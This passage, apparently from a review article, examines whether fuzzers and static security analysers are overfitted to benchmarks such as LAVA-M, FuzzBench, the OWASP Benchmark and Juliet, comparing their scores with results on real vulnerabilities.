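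Newer targets were harder overall, though not by much. Bundt and colleagues divided each collection into easy and hard targets. The median discovery time was about one minute on the easy LAVA-M targets and four minutes on the easy Rode0day ones. On the hard Rode0day targets it was about three hours, well within an ordinary fuzzing run. Hand-placed bugs were about as hard to find as those from the improved LAVA. Apocalypse, a separate injection tool, produced more difficult bugs, but the study included only four.

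Another experimental method places bugs just beyond the code that earlier fuzzing has covered. The fuzzers found only one of the 97 bugs in the target that used this method. These bugs seem to have the difficulty that LAVA-M lacked, but LAVA supplies no inputs that trigger them, so some may be impossible to reach. Bundt and colleagues concluded that injected bugs were worth improving, but advised against using LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day targets in future evaluations.

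### A fit to the suite, without proof of tuning

The two experiments on triggers show that high scores on LAVA-M depend heavily on bugs being triggered by a single constant. Removing Angora's extracted constants made random search worse, and replacing the single constant with an equation made most dictionaries ineffective. In both experiments, the fuzzers still had to find an injected memory error.

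The result doesn't apply equally to every fuzzer. Angora found the tcpdump bug fastest, and it found the most bugs on two of the 16 Rode0day targets. On four others it failed to generate any new inputs. Bundt and colleagues attributed this to its taint-tracking software, a weakness unrelated to magic values.

The evidence that developers tuned their fuzzers to LAVA-M is much weaker. In their follow-up post, Zeller and colleagues call the match between LAVA's bugs and the features that fuzzers like Angora exploit "striking", and warn that researchers may optimise for a benchmark "knowingly or unknowingly". But a close match can occur without tuning. AFL has supported dictionaries since January 2015, the year before LAVA's creators published their paper, so its developer can't have added them to raise a LAVA-M score. Dictionaries were enough for AFL to match nearly all the published tools.

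Evidence of tuning would have to come from the development process, such as a record of changes that a team kept because they raised its LAVA-M score, even though they did nothing for other programs. Angora's public history starts too late to include such a record. Bundt and colleagues could not test Redqueen on their harder triggers because it needs administrator access and a processor feature that their computers did not offer.

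Researchers have largely stopped treating LAVA-M as a measure of a fuzzer's general ability. Schloegel and colleagues report that the field now considers it flawed, and that recent papers often include it only so that readers can compare their results with older ones. Paaßen and Davi call it the most prominent case of overfitting, which they define as doing disproportionately well on the problems in a particular test set, even if no one tuned the tool for them.

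Their own test set, for programs written in Rust, measures how quickly a fuzzer reaches code marked "unsafe", where the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety. It contains no injected bugs, and the markings are already in the source code, so the measurement adds no artificial trigger for a fuzzer to exploit. But reaching unsafe code does not mean finding a bug in it, so the test set does not directly measure bug-finding, which LAVA was built to measure.

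## FuzzBench: rankings that depend on the chosen programs and seeds

In 2018, Klees and colleagues called for an agreed fuzzing benchmark and warned that once a static suite came into common use, developers might adopt heuristics that raise scores on its programs but are "not of fundamental advantage". They proposed pairing a fixed suite with a part that changes frequently. A recurring competition could supply the changing part, because entrants who don't know the target programs in advance have a reason to develop general techniques. Old targets could later join the fixed suite. Rode0day was already such a competition, though it used injected bugs.

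Google's FuzzBench runs fuzzers on real open-source programs instead of programs with injected bugs. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) note in *The Things That Count* that it is the only example of a well-established benchmark in the fuzzing research guidelines by Schloegel and colleagues. But its programs are public, so developers can test against them repeatedly, a situation that worried Klees and colleagues.

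### How FuzzBench scores a fuzzer

FuzzBench runs each fuzzer on a program with a set of seeds, usually for about a day, and repeats the run many times. At regular intervals it copies the inputs the fuzzer has kept and runs them through a separate build of the program that counts how often each branch executes. The fuzzer's score is its branch coverage, the number of branches its inputs reached at least once. Every fuzzer's inputs go through the same build, so a fuzzer's own way of counting branches can't raise its score.

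Such comparisons are expensive. In an example from Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, five fuzzers each run 20 times for 24 hours on 23 programs. That takes

5 × 23 × 20 × 24 = 55,200

A FuzzBench experiment can take more than six CPU-years, but Google lets researchers run experiments on its cloud for free. This makes careful comparisons affordable and also makes it cheap for a developer to score one version after another.

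Coverage is a substitute for counting bugs, since a fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) found a very strong correlation between coverage and bug counts across ten fuzzers and 24 programs, but the two measures agreed only moderately on which fuzzers were best. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bug counts favoured different fuzzers on 10% to 15% of programs. Böhme showed this result again in his 2025 keynote, *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress. Or Are They?* A fuzzer can therefore rise in a coverage ranking without finding more bugs, even if FuzzBench's programs are perfectly representative.

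### The concern about AFL++

AFL++ is a successor to AFL that combines techniques from many research fuzzers. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) counted more than 100 FuzzBench experiments on AFL++ in two years. They credited FuzzBench with helping AFL++ improve rapidly, but reported serious concerns that its developers had overfitted it to the benchmark. They quoted the fuzzing researcher Brandon Falk, who complained of "people optimizing against a benchmark, not reality". His remark criticised FuzzBench's style of evaluation in general and included no measurement of AFL++.

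In their advice to researchers, the developers closely associate AFL++ with FuzzBench. Their documentation, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, asks people who compare fuzzers to use FuzzBench's AFL++ setup or turn on a particular build option, though this may only be a precaution against testing AFL++ with its best features switched off. When the developers tested AFL++'s features against one another in 2020, they found that the value of each depended heavily on the target program. Choosing default settings by FuzzBench score therefore favours settings that suit FuzzBench's programs, and other programs may need different ones.

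More than 100 experiments gave the developers ample opportunity to tune AFL++, and they probably did. Showing overfitting would require running successive versions of AFL++ on comparable programs that the developers had never used. Wolff and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the makeup of the suite, using only programs from FuzzBench, and did not run this test.

### One program, two sets of seeds

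Their opening example tests four fuzzers (AFL, AFL++, LibFuzzer, and the LibFuzzer variant Entropic) on a single program, the colour-management library lcms. They compared the fuzzers twice, first with seeds that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier runs, then with seeds that AFL had generated.

| Place | Seeds from LibFuzzer | Seeds from AFL |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | LibFuzzer |
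| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
| 4 | LibFuzzer | AFL |

With LibFuzzer's seeds, a randomly chosen AFL run had an 85% chance of covering more branches than a randomly chosen LibFuzzer run. With AFL's seeds, the chance was below 1%. All four fuzzers did worse with AFL's seeds, but AFL and AFL++ lost the most. Wolff and colleagues had suspected that seeds from one fuzzer would disadvantage that fuzzer and its relatives. A plausible reason is that the seeds already cover the code that fuzzer can easily reach, which leaves it little to add.

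Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For n fuzzers, where d is the number of places each one moves, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

AFL++ and LibFuzzer each move two places, and Entropic and AFL each move one. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0, which is the average for two random orderings.

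The fuzzers didn't change between the two comparisons, so tuning can't explain the difference. Herrera, Gunadi and Magrath (2021) had already found that fuzzing results vary significantly with the seeds, or starting inputs.

### Which properties moved which fuzzer

For the main experiment, Wolff and colleagues ran the same four fuzzers on 11 FuzzBench programs, including a font renderer, several image libraries and the SQLite database. Each fuzzer ran 24 times on each program, for 24 hours each time. For every run, they drew a fresh set of seeds from the large collection built up by Google's OSS-Fuzz service and gave the same set to all four fuzzers. They mostly drew small sets, because a large set may already cover nearly everything the full collection covers.

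The researchers recorded the number of seeds, their average size and running time, and their coverage before fuzzing began. They also recorded the program's size and the makeup of its code, such as its share of equality comparisons. They then replaced the measured values with ranks so that a few extreme runs could not dominate the analysis.

Final coverage rose with program size (ρ = 0.74), the number of seeds (0.74) and the seeds' initial coverage (0.78). If these properties helped every fuzzer equally, they would not affect the ranking. But LibFuzzer fell in the ranking on larger programs and when its seeds were larger, slower or covered more code. AFL rose with larger seeds and higher initial coverage, and AFL++ rose on larger programs. No property had a statistically significant effect on Entropic's place. (The 2022 text gives conflicting accounts of whether slow seeds helped or hurt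 AFL++.)

To compare these effects with the effect of choosing a different fuzzer, Wolff and colleagues fitted a regression:

R = α + ΣβₚXₚ + ΣγfYf + Σωₚ,fXₚYf.

R is a fuzzer's predicted place, where 1 is the best. Xₚ is the number of ranks by which property p differs from a reference level, and Yf is 1 for fuzzer f and 0 for the others. LibFuzzer is the reference fuzzer, so α is its predicted place when every property is at the reference level, and βₚ is the effect of property p on that place. γf is the gap between fuzzer f and LibFuzzer at the reference level, and ωₚ,f is how much property p changes that gap.

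For AFL++ and program size, the estimates are γ = −1.1 and ω = −0.22. If a program is X places above the median in size and the seed properties stay at their reference levels, the predicted gap between AFL++ and LibFuzzer is

−1.1 − 0.22X.

Among the 11 programs, AFL++ ranks about one place ahead of LibFuzzer on the program of median size, 2.2 places ahead on the largest, and level with it on the smallest. FuzzBench's maintainers could therefore change AFL++'s apparent lead by choosing larger or smaller programs.

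The estimate for size comes from only 11 programs, and some other feature that large programs share could be the cause. The effects of the seeds also differed between programs. Higher initial coverage raised AFL++'s rank relative to Entropic's on the JPEG library but lowered it on a library that captures network traffic. When the effects in the regression could vary by program, it explained 81% of the variation in rank, which Wolff and colleagues described as a considerable improvement in fit. A benchmark with different programs could therefore produce different average effects.

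In 2025 Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury revised the study and retitled it *Fuzzing*. The revision adds controlled experiments, which can establish a cause by changing one property and holding the others constant. It keeps the randomised runs and regression for properties that experimenters cannot alter exactly. One experiment injected delays, according to Wolff's data release (2025). In their summary of the research, Holl and colleagues list the seeds and the programs' execution time among the properties that significantly affect results.

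### Noise that looks like a change in rank

A change in rank is evidence of overfitting only if it is larger than the changes that occur when researchers repeat the same experiment. In the lcms example, AFL++ finished third with AFL's seeds, behind LibFuzzer, even though a random AFL++ run had a 60% chance of beating a random LibFuzzer run. The ranking presumably uses average coverage, which a few poor runs can pull down. If these two closely matched fuzzers swapped places, the correlation between the two rankings would rise from 0 to 0.6. AFL's chance of beating LibFuzzer, however, fell from 85% to less than 1%, which is much too large a change to attribute to variation between runs.

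Many FuzzBench rankings are so close that small disturbances can easily reorder the fuzzers. Wolff and colleagues cite an April 2022 experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs, in which most fuzzers had an average rank within one place of 5.5, although individual programs often had clear winners.

Zhang and colleagues traced some of these disturbances to the speed of the computer. Fuzzers derived from AFL spend more time on inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay can change which input the fuzzer works on next. That choice affects every later input, so two runs that began identically diverge. Using the same starting value for the random-number generator does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues also found that experimenters often run too few repetitions to support their conclusions.

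More repetitions reduce this variation but not the variation that comes from the choice of programs. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of program choice by repeatedly splitting a suite at random into two halves, ranking the fuzzers on each half, and averaging the Spearman correlations between the paired rankings. They used more than 100,000 CPU-hours of runs on FuzzBench and Magma. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly, which on their scale means a correlation of 0.70 to 0.89. Rankings by bugs agreed weakly on FuzzBench (0.10 to 0.39) and moderately on Magma (0.40 to 0.69). Bugs are much rarer than branches, and in the FuzzBench data the fuzzers found none in eight of the 24 programs.

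Half a suite gives a noisier ranking than a whole one. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting an average correlation γ between halves into an estimate for full suites:

2γ / (1 + γ).

Even at the top of the weak range, where γ = 0.39, the result is only 0.56. Two suites of FuzzBench's size and kind would thus rank fuzzers noticeably differently by bugs found, even if no developer had tuned to either suite. A fuzzer that leads in bugs on FuzzBench and falls behind on another suite may simply have been lucky on FuzzBench.

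Coverage rankings are steadier, so a large drop in coverage rank on new programs would be better evidence of overfitting. However, strong agreement between two halves of FuzzBench does not rule out overfitting, because a fuzzer tuned to something that all FuzzBench programs share would do equally well on both halves.

### Faulty coverage counts

Repetition also can't correct a measurement that is wrong in the same way each time. Holl and colleagues examined how FuzzBench collects coverage and found possible errors at every stage. To save time, the measuring software calculates some counts by subtraction. If a program evaluates a condition 1,534 times and the condition is true 1,500 times, the other branch must have run 34 times. In SQLite, parallel threads updated the counters simultaneously and lost some of the increments. One subtraction became

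1,534 − 1,535 = −1,

which the computer stored as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The coverage report then listed about 18 quintillion executions of a branch, and such an error can make a branch count as covered when no input has taken it.

Another error involves HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. Its test setup deliberately makes some memory requests fail, in a sequence that continues from one input to the next. The order of the inputs therefore affects which error-handling code runs. FuzzBench sorts the inputs by size before measuring coverage, so it can record different branches from those the fuzzer reached.

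Some errors could favour particular fuzzers. FuzzBench copies every file in the folder where a fuzzer stores its inputs. AFL++ also keeps its own records there, while LibFuzzer and Honggfuzz keep such files elsewhere. FuzzBench therefore runs AFL++'s records as test inputs and credits AFL++ with any new branches they reach, which could raise its score without any tuning. Holl and colleagues published a registered report, which sets out planned experiments before there are results, and they had not yet measured whether these errors changed any rankings.

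### Remedies and their costs

Magma addresses the weakness of coverage as a measure by counting real bugs, which its maintainers restore in newer versions of the programs. It has grown from 118 bugs to 138, and from seven programs to nine. Restoring bugs is slow manual work that recurs as the programs change, because later changes may make an old bug impossible to restore or trigger. Holl and colleagues report that a newer benchmark, RevBugBench, automates part of this work by undoing security fixes. However, Magma's bugs are public, so developers can tune their fuzzers to them, as they can to FuzzBench's programs.

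Mutation analysis makes that harder by using very many artificial bugs. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) made many small changes to each program's code and counted how many a fuzzer detected. The changes are so numerous and varied that a single trick, such as copying magic values, should not produce a high score. Testing each change separately would take too long, so they tested many together. Even so, evaluating one fuzzer on seven programs took about four CPU-years, roughly three times as much CPU time per fuzzer as in Zhang and colleagues' example with 23 programs. The fuzzers detected only a small percentage of the changes, partly because many faults produce wrong results without a crash. As with LAVA-M, the artificial bugs may also differ from organic ones.

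Researchers can also vary the programs. In *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, Miao, Kummita and colleagues generated 153 programs with individually adjustable features and found that the performance of 11 fuzzers varied with those features. A generator can produce programs that no fuzzer developer has seen, which is similar to what Klees and colleagues wanted from a competition. But generated programs are less realistic than FuzzBench's, and a fuzzer could still exploit patterns that the generator repeats.

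Varying the seeds lets researchers keep testing on real programs, and Wolff and colleagues did it without increasing the number of runs. But each set of seeds gets only one run per fuzzer, so researchers need a regression to separate the effect of the seeds from chance. GreenBench, which builds on FuzzBench, shortens the runs so that testing more combinations takes less computing time. However, Böhme and colleagues found that results after one hour did not agree strongly with results after 23 hours, so shorter runs may be worse at predicting which fuzzer would do best in a full-length run.

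## The OWASP Benchmark and Juliet: scores of static analysers on written test cases

Somebody has to judge whether a static analyser's warning is right, whereas a crash found by a fuzzer already shows that something is wrong. A suite for static analysers therefore needs an answer key that covers both flawed and harmless code, and the easiest way to get one is to write the test cases specially. The OWASP Benchmark, for Java, and Juliet, for C, C++ and Java, are two widely used suites of this kind. Several vendors have publicly described how they worked on their OWASP scores, which is more direct evidence of tuning than anyone has produced for LAVA-M or FuzzBench.

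### How the OWASP Benchmark scores a tool

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released its Benchmark in April 2015 with almost 21,000 test cases. Version 1.2, from 2016, has 2,740, few enough for tools that attack a running application to finish. Each case is a servlet, a small Java program that answers a web request, and tests for one of 11 weaknesses. One is SQL injection, in which a user's input can change the meaning of a database command. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,415 vulnerable cases and 1,325 safe ones. Many safe cases closely resemble vulnerable ones. For example, text from the user's browser enters the program, but the code replaces it with a fixed value before it reaches the dangerous operation. A public file gives the correct answer for every case.

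The score is

score = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the percentage of vulnerable cases that the tool flags and the false-positive rate is the percentage of safe cases that it flags. A tool with rates of 74% and 30% scores 74 − 30 = 44. A tool that flags everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a tool that flags nothing, and tossing a coin for each case would also score about 0. OWASP's scorecards average the rates over the 11 weaknesses, so the 35 cases of one rare kind of injection weigh as much as the 504 cases of SQL injection.

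OWASP warns that most of the cases are considerably simpler than real applications. Vendors whose tools the suite scores have also disputed some of the answers, and have had some say in what it contains. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Early versions of the suite included cases where the hostile text came from a cookie. OWASP counted these as safe, reasoning that an attacker would already need a cross-site scripting flaw to set the cookie. The makers of three tools objected, and according to OWASP's archived wiki, the project removed the cases in August 2015 because it saw good arguments on both sides.

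### What SonarSource tuned and what it refused to tune

SonarSource, the company behind the analyser SonarQube, began building a new security engine in 2018. The engine applies taint analysis, which LAVA uses on running programs, to source code. It looks for ways that a user's input could get from where it enters the program (a source) to an operation where it could do harm (a sink) without passing through a function that cleans it. SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (2019) describes how the company used the OWASP Benchmark to guide the work. (SAST, for static application security testing, is the trade's name for static analysis aimed at security.)

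The developers focused on the 1,572 injection cases. Their first attempt had a true-positive rate of 27% and a false-positive rate of 21%, for a score of 6. They examined the errors and found that the engine had to follow values through arrays, collections and object fields, and that it lacked many sources, sinks and sanitisers. After they made these changes, the rates were 74% and 30%. The changes are all tuning, but they should help elsewhere too, because real Java programs also use collections and fields.

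Many of the remaining false alarms came from test cases where a condition is always true or always false and the vulnerable code is in the branch that never runs. OWASP marks these cases as safe, so to avoid a false alarm an analyser has to work out that no input can make the program take that branch. SonarSource disagreed with the marking and declined to build this analysis. It argued that vulnerable code in an unused branch still needs fixing, because somebody will eventually call it, and that a condition with only one possible outcome is an ordinary bug, for which its product already had separate rules.

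SonarSource also rejected 78% of the 268 path traversal cases, or about 209. In path traversal, user input can lead a program to a file it should not access. These cases count creating a Java `File` object from user input as a flaw, but SonarSource saw no danger until the program reads or writes the file. In total, SonarSource discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases. On the other 1,200, it reported a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, for a score of 84.

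That score of 84 is not comparable with other tools' scores, because SonarSource chose which cases to drop after seeing where its own engine failed, and computed the result with its own script. The fall in false positives from 30% to 1% suggests that most of the false alarms were in the dropped cases, although the engine may also have improved. SonarSource published its rearranged copy of the suite, so others can inspect which cases it dropped.

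SonarSource's reasons for ignoring cases have some merit. It also ignored the suite's 126 cases about "trust boundaries", and it reports that the suite's primary author had proposed removing them because nobody could exploit them. Tristant's *Java SAST Benchmarks*, a later post from the same company, uses one of these cases to show what tuning for them would do. The program in that case stores a value from the user in a session variable named `userid`. A simple rule that flags any user input reaching a session variable could catch this, but it would also flag the same code with a variable named `lang`, which probably just remembers the visitor's preferred language. A vendor that added the rule would score higher on the suite but raise false alarms about a very common programming habit, which is overfitting in the strict sense.

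A score can also change greatly because of software other than the analyser. In 2023 a SonarQube user reported under the 2019 post that OWASP's script for collecting SonarQube's results had stopped working, so the product scored between about 0 and 3. After repairing the script, the user got about 46. SonarSource replied that the script had been broken for at least four years. The same user wrote that auditors for the App Defense Alliance, an industry programme that checks app security, required OWASP Benchmark results alongside an analyser's findings. If the user was right, vendors had a commercial reason to care about the score even if they doubted what it measured.

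### ShiftLeft, Checkmarx and FindSecurityBugs

In *Beating the OWASP Benchmark* (2021), Yamaguchi, Horne and colleagues reported that the analyser from ShiftLeft, another vendor, flagged every vulnerable case and 26% of the safe ones, for a score of 74 on the full suite. Readers could repeat the test on ShiftLeft's platform with OWASP's official scoring.

Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the result to how much context their tool tracks. A basic rule for cross-site scripting might flag any user input that reaches a print command without first passing through a cleaning function. ShiftLeft's rule also checks that the print command writes to a web page, by tracing how the program set up the object that does the printing. This check doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the test cases. They nevertheless describe the cases as "quite simplistic" and encourage readers to make them more complex and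 see whether the tool still finds the flaws. That experiment could help distinguish a general ability to find flaws from a fit to the suite, but they give no results from it.

Checkmarx gives users instructions that come much closer to overfitting. By default its analyser reports vulnerabilities in code that can never run, which the OWASP Benchmark counts as false alarms. In a note on OWASP's project page, Checkmarx tells users how to override the relevant query before running the suite, so that dead code doesn't lower the score. The override removes findings that the company says security experts expect and want. OWASP's old wiki carried the same note, and also stated that the suite contained no dead code, at least not intentionally. Checkmarx is open about the change, and OWASP asks anyone who publishes a result to disclose such changes, but the note doesn't give the size of the gain.

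Another accusation of tuning concerns FindSecurityBugs, a free add-on that gives security rules to the Java analyser FindBugs and its successor SpotBugs. The security firm Secodis reports that the add-on's OWASP score rose from 11.65% in version 1.4.0 to 39.1% in version 1.4.6, well above the 23% average for commercial tools. Secodis considers it "pretty clear" that the developers tuned the add-on to the suite. OWASP publishes scorecards for several versions and presents them as a record of the developers' improvements. Tuning could explain the rise, but the developers could also have fixed general weaknesses, as SonarSource did when it added support for collections to its engine. Secodis reports no results for either version on other code.

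### Seven tools on 165 real vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between the OWASP Benchmark and real Java code. They started with 161 Java analysers and kept seven that were free, maintained, documented and usable from a command line. For the real cases, they collected 165 open-source programs, each with one publicly catalogued vulnerability, in versions from before and after the developers fixed it. Building this set took 13.5 person-months.

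Li and colleagues credited a tool with finding a real vulnerability if it flagged the right method (Java's term for a function) and named the right kind of weakness. On the OWASP Benchmark, they used the F1 score.

| Tool | F1 on OWASP Benchmark | Real vulnerabilities found, of 165 | Of these, still flagged after the fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 16 |
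| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube (free edition) | 27.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 4 |

Horusec, the best tool on real code, found 12.7% of the vulnerabilities. All seven tools together found 48 and missed 117, or 70.9%. Horusec mostly matches text patterns, yet on real code it outperformed tools that trace data flow, despite having one of the lower scores on the OWASP Benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark and real-code rankings is about zero, largely because Contrast came first on the benchmark and last on real code. Without Contrast, the correlation rises to about 0.5, but with so few tools both figures are weak evidence.

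The last column matters as much as the number of vulnerabilities found. SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs gave the same warning about 16 of its 17 vulnerabilities after developers had repaired them, so in those cases the warning was triggered by features of the code that the repair had not changed. OWASP's formula subtracts false alarms, and the paired versions allow a rough equivalent. Horusec would score (21 − 6)/165, or about 9 on OWASP's scale, and SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs would score (17 − 16)/165, or less than 1.

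On real code, the totals depend heavily on the rule for giving credit. If any warning in the right file is enough, Semgrep's total rises from 9 to 60 and Horusec's from 21 to 57, though some of those matches must be accidental. The F1 scores can't be converted into OWASP scores, because Li and colleagues must have counted something other than one verdict per case. They report that Insider found 23.9% of the 1,415 vulnerable cases, or about 338, and that 9.8% of its alarms were correct. With one verdict per case, about 20% of its alarms would have been correct even if it had also flagged all 1,325 safe cases.

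### Explanations other than tuning

The real vulnerabilities belong to 37 weakness types and the OWASP cases to 11, so part of the difference could come from types that the suite leaves out. The largest of these is unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker can supply. It accounts for 57 of the 165 real vulnerabilities, 38 of them from a single library, jackson-databind. The seven tools together missed 52 of these 57, but they also missed 65 of the other 108, or 60%. Missing rules explain even less of the difference, because only 3 of the 117 undetected vulnerabilities were of a type that no tool had a rule for. Li and colleagues considered another 24 hard for any static analyser, such as those in which an attacker exhausts a program's memory.

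They also chose tools in a way that favoured the suite. Each tool had to detect at least two types of vulnerability on synthetic suites such as the OWASP Benchmark, and they excluded some well-known analysers, including Infer, partly for this reason. This guaranteed that every tool would score above zero on written cases, but not on real ones. The threshold was low, though, as Insider's 13.9% shows, so the rule can't explain scores above 80%.

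In one of OWASP's path traversal cases, the program reads a cookie, decodes its value and uses it in a file name, all within a few lines of one method. Li and colleagues compare this with a real path traversal flaw, where one method partly cleans a path and stores it in an object, and another method later reads it and opens the resource. To find the real flaw, an analyser has to follow the value between methods and recognise that the cleaning was inadequate.

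The paper says that CodeQL and SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs found every path traversal case in the suite but only 16.7% of the real path traversal vulnerabilities. This comparison would be ideal because it holds the type of weakness constant, but the paper also says that the seven tools hardly detected the suite's path traversal cases, and it gives CodeQL an F1 score of only 36.0% on the group that contains them. SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs scored 75.4% on that group, which fits the claim better, so the comparison is more believable for that tool than for CodeQL.

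Real vulnerabilities in public catalogues are also likely to be ones that common static analysers miss, because many open-source developers run these tools and may fix what they report before release. Written test cases don't have this bias. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, cites a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one such tool. The comparison of LAVA's injected bugs with organic bugs in the `file` program had the same problem, because Google had fuzzed `file` for years.

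Li and colleagues' results are even weaker evidence about SonarSource's tuning, because the study tested the free Community Edition and SonarSource released its new engine in the commercial Developer Edition. The low figures for SonarQube in the table therefore don't measure the engine that SonarSource had developed against the OWASP Benchmark.

### Juliet and the SATE exercises

Juliet is an older and much larger suite from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (2015), describe how it works. Each case is one or two pages of code about a single type of weakness. In the cases they used, one function contains the flaw and has "bad" in its name, and one or more similar functions without the flaw have "good" in theirs. A script can therefore grade a tool automatically by checking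 which functions it flagged. (The names would give the answers away to a machine-learned detector, unless somebody removed them first.)

The NSA chose weakness types that were common, easy to exploit, or already detectable by existing tools. The last criterion makes sense for a suite meant to compare analysers, since a case that every tool misses cannot distinguish them. But it makes the average score on Juliet a poor guide to how many of the flaws in ordinary software an analyser would find.

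The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined Juliet with real programs in its Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), a series that began in 2008. For the fourth, NIST examined the output of five tools on Juliet and on four open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. Running the same tools on both kinds of code is a better design than using a written suite alone. Grading was difficult because tools label the same flaw differently, and NIST concluded that it needed better categories and a better procedure for matching warnings to cases. At the same event, the NSA presented its own tests on Juliet, in which 21% of the C and C++ vulnerabilities and 27% of the Java ones were missed by every tool. The NSA did not name the tools or publish their individual results.

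Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi used a similar pairing for three commercial analysers, which they call A, B and C. They limited the Juliet part to weakness types that all three tools were supposed to cover, which left 21,265 C and C++ cases of 22 types and 7,516 Java cases of 19 types. The table gives each tool's results over all cases, with the difference calculated by OWASP's formula.

| Tool | Language | Flawed functions found | Sound functions flagged | Difference |
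|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | C/C++ | 25% | 35% | −10 |
| B | C/C++ | 32% | 12% | 20 |
| C | C/C++ | 59% | 7% | 52 |
| A | Java | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| B | Java | 26% | 19% | 7 |
| C | Java | 3% | 1% | 2 |

All of the tools missed every flaw in six of the 22 C and C++ weakness types and two of the 19 Java types. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe detection rates near or below 50% as comparable to random guessing or worse. That is too harsh, because a tool that guessed would flag sound functions as often as flawed ones. When false alarms are counted, five of the six results are better than guessing, though those for Java are only slightly better. The grading was also strict. A warning about a flawed function counted as a detection only if it named the right type of weakness or a closely related one, whereas any security warning about a sound function counted as a false alarm.

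They then ran the tools on three real programs with 44 known vulnerabilities: the compression tool Gzip, the mail server Dovecot and the web server Tomcat. Tool A found eight, tool B three and tool C six. None found any of Dovecot's eight vulnerabilities, even though tool A issued 8,263 warnings about that program.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi treat the results on real programs as confirming the tools' poor results on Juliet. The tools did worse on real C programs than on Juliet, finding at most one of 12 vulnerabilities. But two of the three tools did better on real Java code. Tool A found 22% of Tomcat's vulnerabilities and 14% of Juliet's Java flaws, and tool C found 16% and 3%. Juliet's makeup partly explains this. Three weakness types supply 88% of its Java cases, so a tool that handles those types badly gets a low total however well it does on the other 16. Weighting every type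 equally raises tool C's Juliet score from 3% to 36%. The Tomcat sample also has only 32 vulnerabilities, so a few more or fewer detections would change the comparison.

These tools therefore didn't show the pattern that overfitting would predict, which is doing well on Juliet but failing elsewhere. Their vendors may have tuned them to the suite and gained little, or may never have tried. Juliet had been public for several years, so a public answer key doesn't by itself ensure high scores.

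### Six C analysers on real programs

Other studies have reported much higher scores on Juliet. Lipp and colleagues cite one in which Infer, an analyser from Meta, found 79% of the vulnerabilities in four categories of weakness. To see whether such rates held on real programs, they tested Infer, four other free C analysers and one unnamed commercial product on 192 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 111 came from Magma, the collection of restored bugs that fuzzing researchers use, and the rest from binutils and the video tool FFmpeg.

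The result again depends on what counts as finding a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities affect several functions, so Lipp and colleagues applied four rules, which differed in whether a tool had to flag one affected function or all of them, and whether it had to name the right class of weakness.

| What a tool had to do | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag one affected function | 47% | 30% |
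| Flag one, with the right class | 70% | 57% |
| Flag all affected functions | 64% | 43% |
| Flag all, with the right class | 80% | 69% |

The commercial tool was the best single tool under every rule. The next best found only about 30% of the vulnerabilities under the most lenient rule, and Infer was among the three weakest, so it must have found fewer. That is far below 79%, but the two figures come from different studies, which covered different types of weakness. Lipp and colleagues also had to use a 2018 version of Infer, because newer ones would not run on the old system that some of the programs needed. CodeQL produced no results for binutils after more than two weeks, and they counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed in its total.

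Their data also reveal a weakness in OWASP's formula that has nothing to do with tuning. About half of the cases in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable. In the programs that Lipp and colleagues used, 223 of 55,203 functions contained one of the vulnerabilities, or about 0.4%. Suppose a tool flags 74% of vulnerable code and 30% of safe code in both places. On the OWASP Benchmark, the share of its alarms that are correct would be

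0.74 × 1,415 / (0.74 × 1,415 + 0.30 × 1,325) ≈ 72%.

On the real programs it would be

0.74 × 223 / (0.74 × 223 + 0.30 × 54,980) ≈ 1%.

The tool scores 44 both times because the formula does not account for how common vulnerabilities are. A developer who chose it for that score could expect only about one in 100 alarms to be correct. Some of the other 99 might point to undiscovered vulnerabilities, but most probably do not. An analyser can therefore score as well on real code as on the test suite and still be of little use.

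### Tuning on record, with little proof of overfitting

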